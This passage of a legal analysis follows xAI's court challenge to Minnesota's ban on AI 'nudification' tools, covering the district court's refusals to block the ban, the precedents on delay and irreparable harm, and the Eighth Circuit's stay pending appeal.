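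xAI has a way to avoid counting altogether. If the ban has a defect that is present every time the state applies it, the ratio doesn't matter. The missing knowledge requirement is the obvious candidate, since the Supreme Court has required some guilty knowledge even for child pornography and obscenity, at least in criminal cases. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), decided after *Moody*, the federal appeals court for the western states blocked part of a California law on children's privacy because that part raised the same First Amendment problem for every business it covered. Minnesota would reply that its ban is civil and that nobody has a right to make sexual pictures of children by accident.

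xAI could also ask for a narrower ruling that Minnesota may not apply the ban to a general image generator with serious filters. The ban would then stay in force against apps that promise to undress any girl. Both sides might find this compromise uncomfortable, but it fits the evidence better than upholding or striking down the whole ban. Ellison's lawyers say xAI cannot bring such a claim before the state has enforced the law against it, though courts sometimes hear these claims earlier if the threat of enforcement is real enough.

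### Judge Frank's two refusals

Judge Frank has not had to choose between these arguments. xAI filed its complaint on July 27. It asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the ban took effect and 83 days after Governor Walz signed it. The judge asked the two sides to try to agree on a way to keep things as they were while he heard the case on a normal schedule, but they couldn't agree.

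His two-page ruling of July 31, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), refuses a temporary restraining order because a delay like xAI's suggests that the harm is not immediate. It sets a hearing for August 19 and does not address the First Amendment. Masnick, who thinks xAI is right about the law, wrote that the ruling "may not mean very much at all." He also found xAI's conduct a little weak, because the company had warned of big changes if the court did not act by Saturday and then announced none.

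At the August hearing, Dunn, representing xAI, said the legislature had not weighed the free speech problems before passing the ban. Kimble, representing the state, replied that tools like Grok put no real barrier in front of anyone who wants a nudified image. Judge Frank reserved his decision.

The judge denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. The Attorney General's Office quotes him as writing that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

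Ellison said he was proud to defend the law, and his office presented the ruling as a victory. It was a victory in that the ban stayed in force, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether the ban violated the First Amendment. He called the constitutional issues complex, MPR News reports, and said the court would examine them fully as the case went on. He probably did not find xAI's claim overwhelming, since he left the ban in force, but he did not call it hopeless either, and his view could be almost anywhere in between.

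### Is the loss of speech an irreparable harm?

The September ruling depends on an arguable point of law. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), the Supreme Court's lead opinion said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. The full Eighth Circuit followed that opinion in *Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life v. Swanson* (2012), writing that when a challenger has shown a likely First Amendment violation, the other requirements for an injunction are generally satisfied. If so, a judge can't safely decide the case on irreparable harm without addressing the constitutional question.

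Ellison's lawyers rely on later decisions by smaller panels of the same court. The most useful is *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026). A trial judge had found that the challengers would probably win their First Amendment claim and had presumed that they met the other requirements for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit reversed, holding that irreparable harm needs "a separate inquiry," and expressed no view on the First Amendment claim. A panel can't overrule the full court, but the word "generally" in *Swanson* leaves room for exceptions, and a challenger's waiting too long may justify one.

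The state also argues that xAI stands to lose only money, which is "readily compensable with damages." This is the weakest part of its brief, because the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents a company from collecting damages from a state in federal court. The Eighth Circuit held in *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996) that a threatened loss counts as irreparable if it can't be recovered. The state argues more convincingly that xAI has not shown it would lose much.

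### Kohls v. Ellison

The state's strongest precedent on delay comes from a challenge to another Minnesota deepfake law, which the state passed in May 2023 to combat election deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a YouTube video in which an AI-generated Vice President Kamala Harris said things she had never said. He labeled it a parody. Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody, and Mary Franson, a Republican member of Minnesota's legislature, shared Musk's post. Kohls and Franson then sued to stop Ellison from enforcing the law.

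The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) refused to block the state's election deepfake law in January 2025, and three Eighth Circuit judges agreed with it on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of their opinion. The judges held that Kohls had no standing. His labels told viewers that the videos were not real, so the videos were not deepfakes under the law and he had nothing to fear from it. He also said that the law would discourage others from sharing his work, but he had no evidence, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

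Franson had standing because she had shared the video without a label, but she lost because she had waited 16 months to sue. She cited the law's 2024 amendments to explain the delay, but they changed only the penalties and the dates on which the law applied. She had also voted for the law. The court did not address whether the law was constitutional. Kohls and Franson had hoped for guidance on that, but the court replied that it does not give guidance on questions it does not need to decide.

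Judge Frank cited the trial court's decision in that case when he refused the restraining order. The comparison shows that delay can defeat a free speech claim before a court considers its merits. But xAI sued 81 days after the governor signed the law, before it took effect, whereas Franson waited 16 months, until the law being challenged had been in force for more than a year. Eighty-one days does not seem very long for a large company deciding whether to sue a state.

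Ellison's lawyers have a better comparison in the same legislature's ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That ban was also due to take effect on August 1. Challengers began suing in May, both sides had time to file full briefs, and a judge ruled on July 27, the day xAI filed its complaint. So xAI could have had a decision before August if it had sued earlier.

*Kohls* also matters for standing. xAI is in a stronger position than Kohls was, because the ban applies to it directly and it can point to a possible penalty. But if xAI wants to rely on the ban's effect on its users, it will need the kind of evidence Kohls lacked. The extra moderation it reported in Minnesota might provide some of that evidence.

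### The appeals court's one sentence

xAI appealed and asked the Eighth Circuit to suspend the ban in the meantime. It disputed the finding that it had delayed, and said that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified images, according to MPR News. Minnesota opposed the request. On October 2 the court granted it in one sentence, without explaining its reasoning, as reported in CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

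The judges did not explain their order, so nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded them. Courts generally weigh the same four factors for an injunction during an appeal as for a preliminary injunction, and one of them is whether the challenger is likely to win. The judges presumably thought that xAI had at least a serious case, and that Judge Frank may have been too hard on it over the delay. That is more encouraging for xAI than anything that happened in his courtroom. But they might object only to the ban's lack of a knowledge requirement, and the judges who eventually decide the appeal will be free to disagree with an order made at such an early stage.

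The order may also protect only xAI. News reports describe it as putting the law on hold, but xAI had asked Judge Frank only to stop the state from enforcing the ban against xAI itself. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the parties before them need. Unless the Eighth Circuit went further than xAI's request, Ellison may still be able to enforce the ban against other providers, including apps whose only function is nudification.

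An order protecting xAI from the state's penalties would not necessarily prevent private lawsuits against it. Ellison is the only defendant, and an order against him would not ordinarily stop a woman from suing a provider that had nudified her picture.

### What the appeal may settle

The appeal was still pending on November 4, when Kosseff wrote that it may clarify some of the First Amendment's limits on regulating AI. But the Eighth Circuit could easily decide the appeal without addressing those limits, because the question before it is whether Judge Frank abused his discretion in refusing an injunction. If the judges think he was entitled to hold the delay against xAI, they can say so in a few pages, as they did in *Kohls*. The ban would then come back into force against xAI, and its constitutionality would remain uncertain.

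They could also decide that the delay was reasonable and send the case back for Judge Frank to consider the First Amendment. That would be sensible, because *Moody* calls for a fuller record than either side has produced, and appeals courts are poorly equipped to gather evidence. Or they could rule that the ban probably violates the First Amendment, most likely because it punishes providers that did not know about a picture and tried to prevent it. That ruling would be only a prediction about who will win, and the lawsuit would continue.

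If the result depends on what counts as an "intimate part," the federal judges can ask the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret the term, as Ellison's lawyers have suggested. The US Supreme Court did much the same in the Virginia booksellers' case, when it asked Virginia's highest court what that state's law covered before deciding whether it was valid.

Judge Frank still has the main case. In August, Minnesota also asked him to dismiss it, as Mealey's reported. If the case survives that motion, xAI can produce the figures on lawful pictures that it has not yet offered. Its delay in suing will matter much less by then. In *Kohls*, the Eighth Circuit said that Franson's delay ruled out only a temporary injunction and that she could still seek a permanent one.
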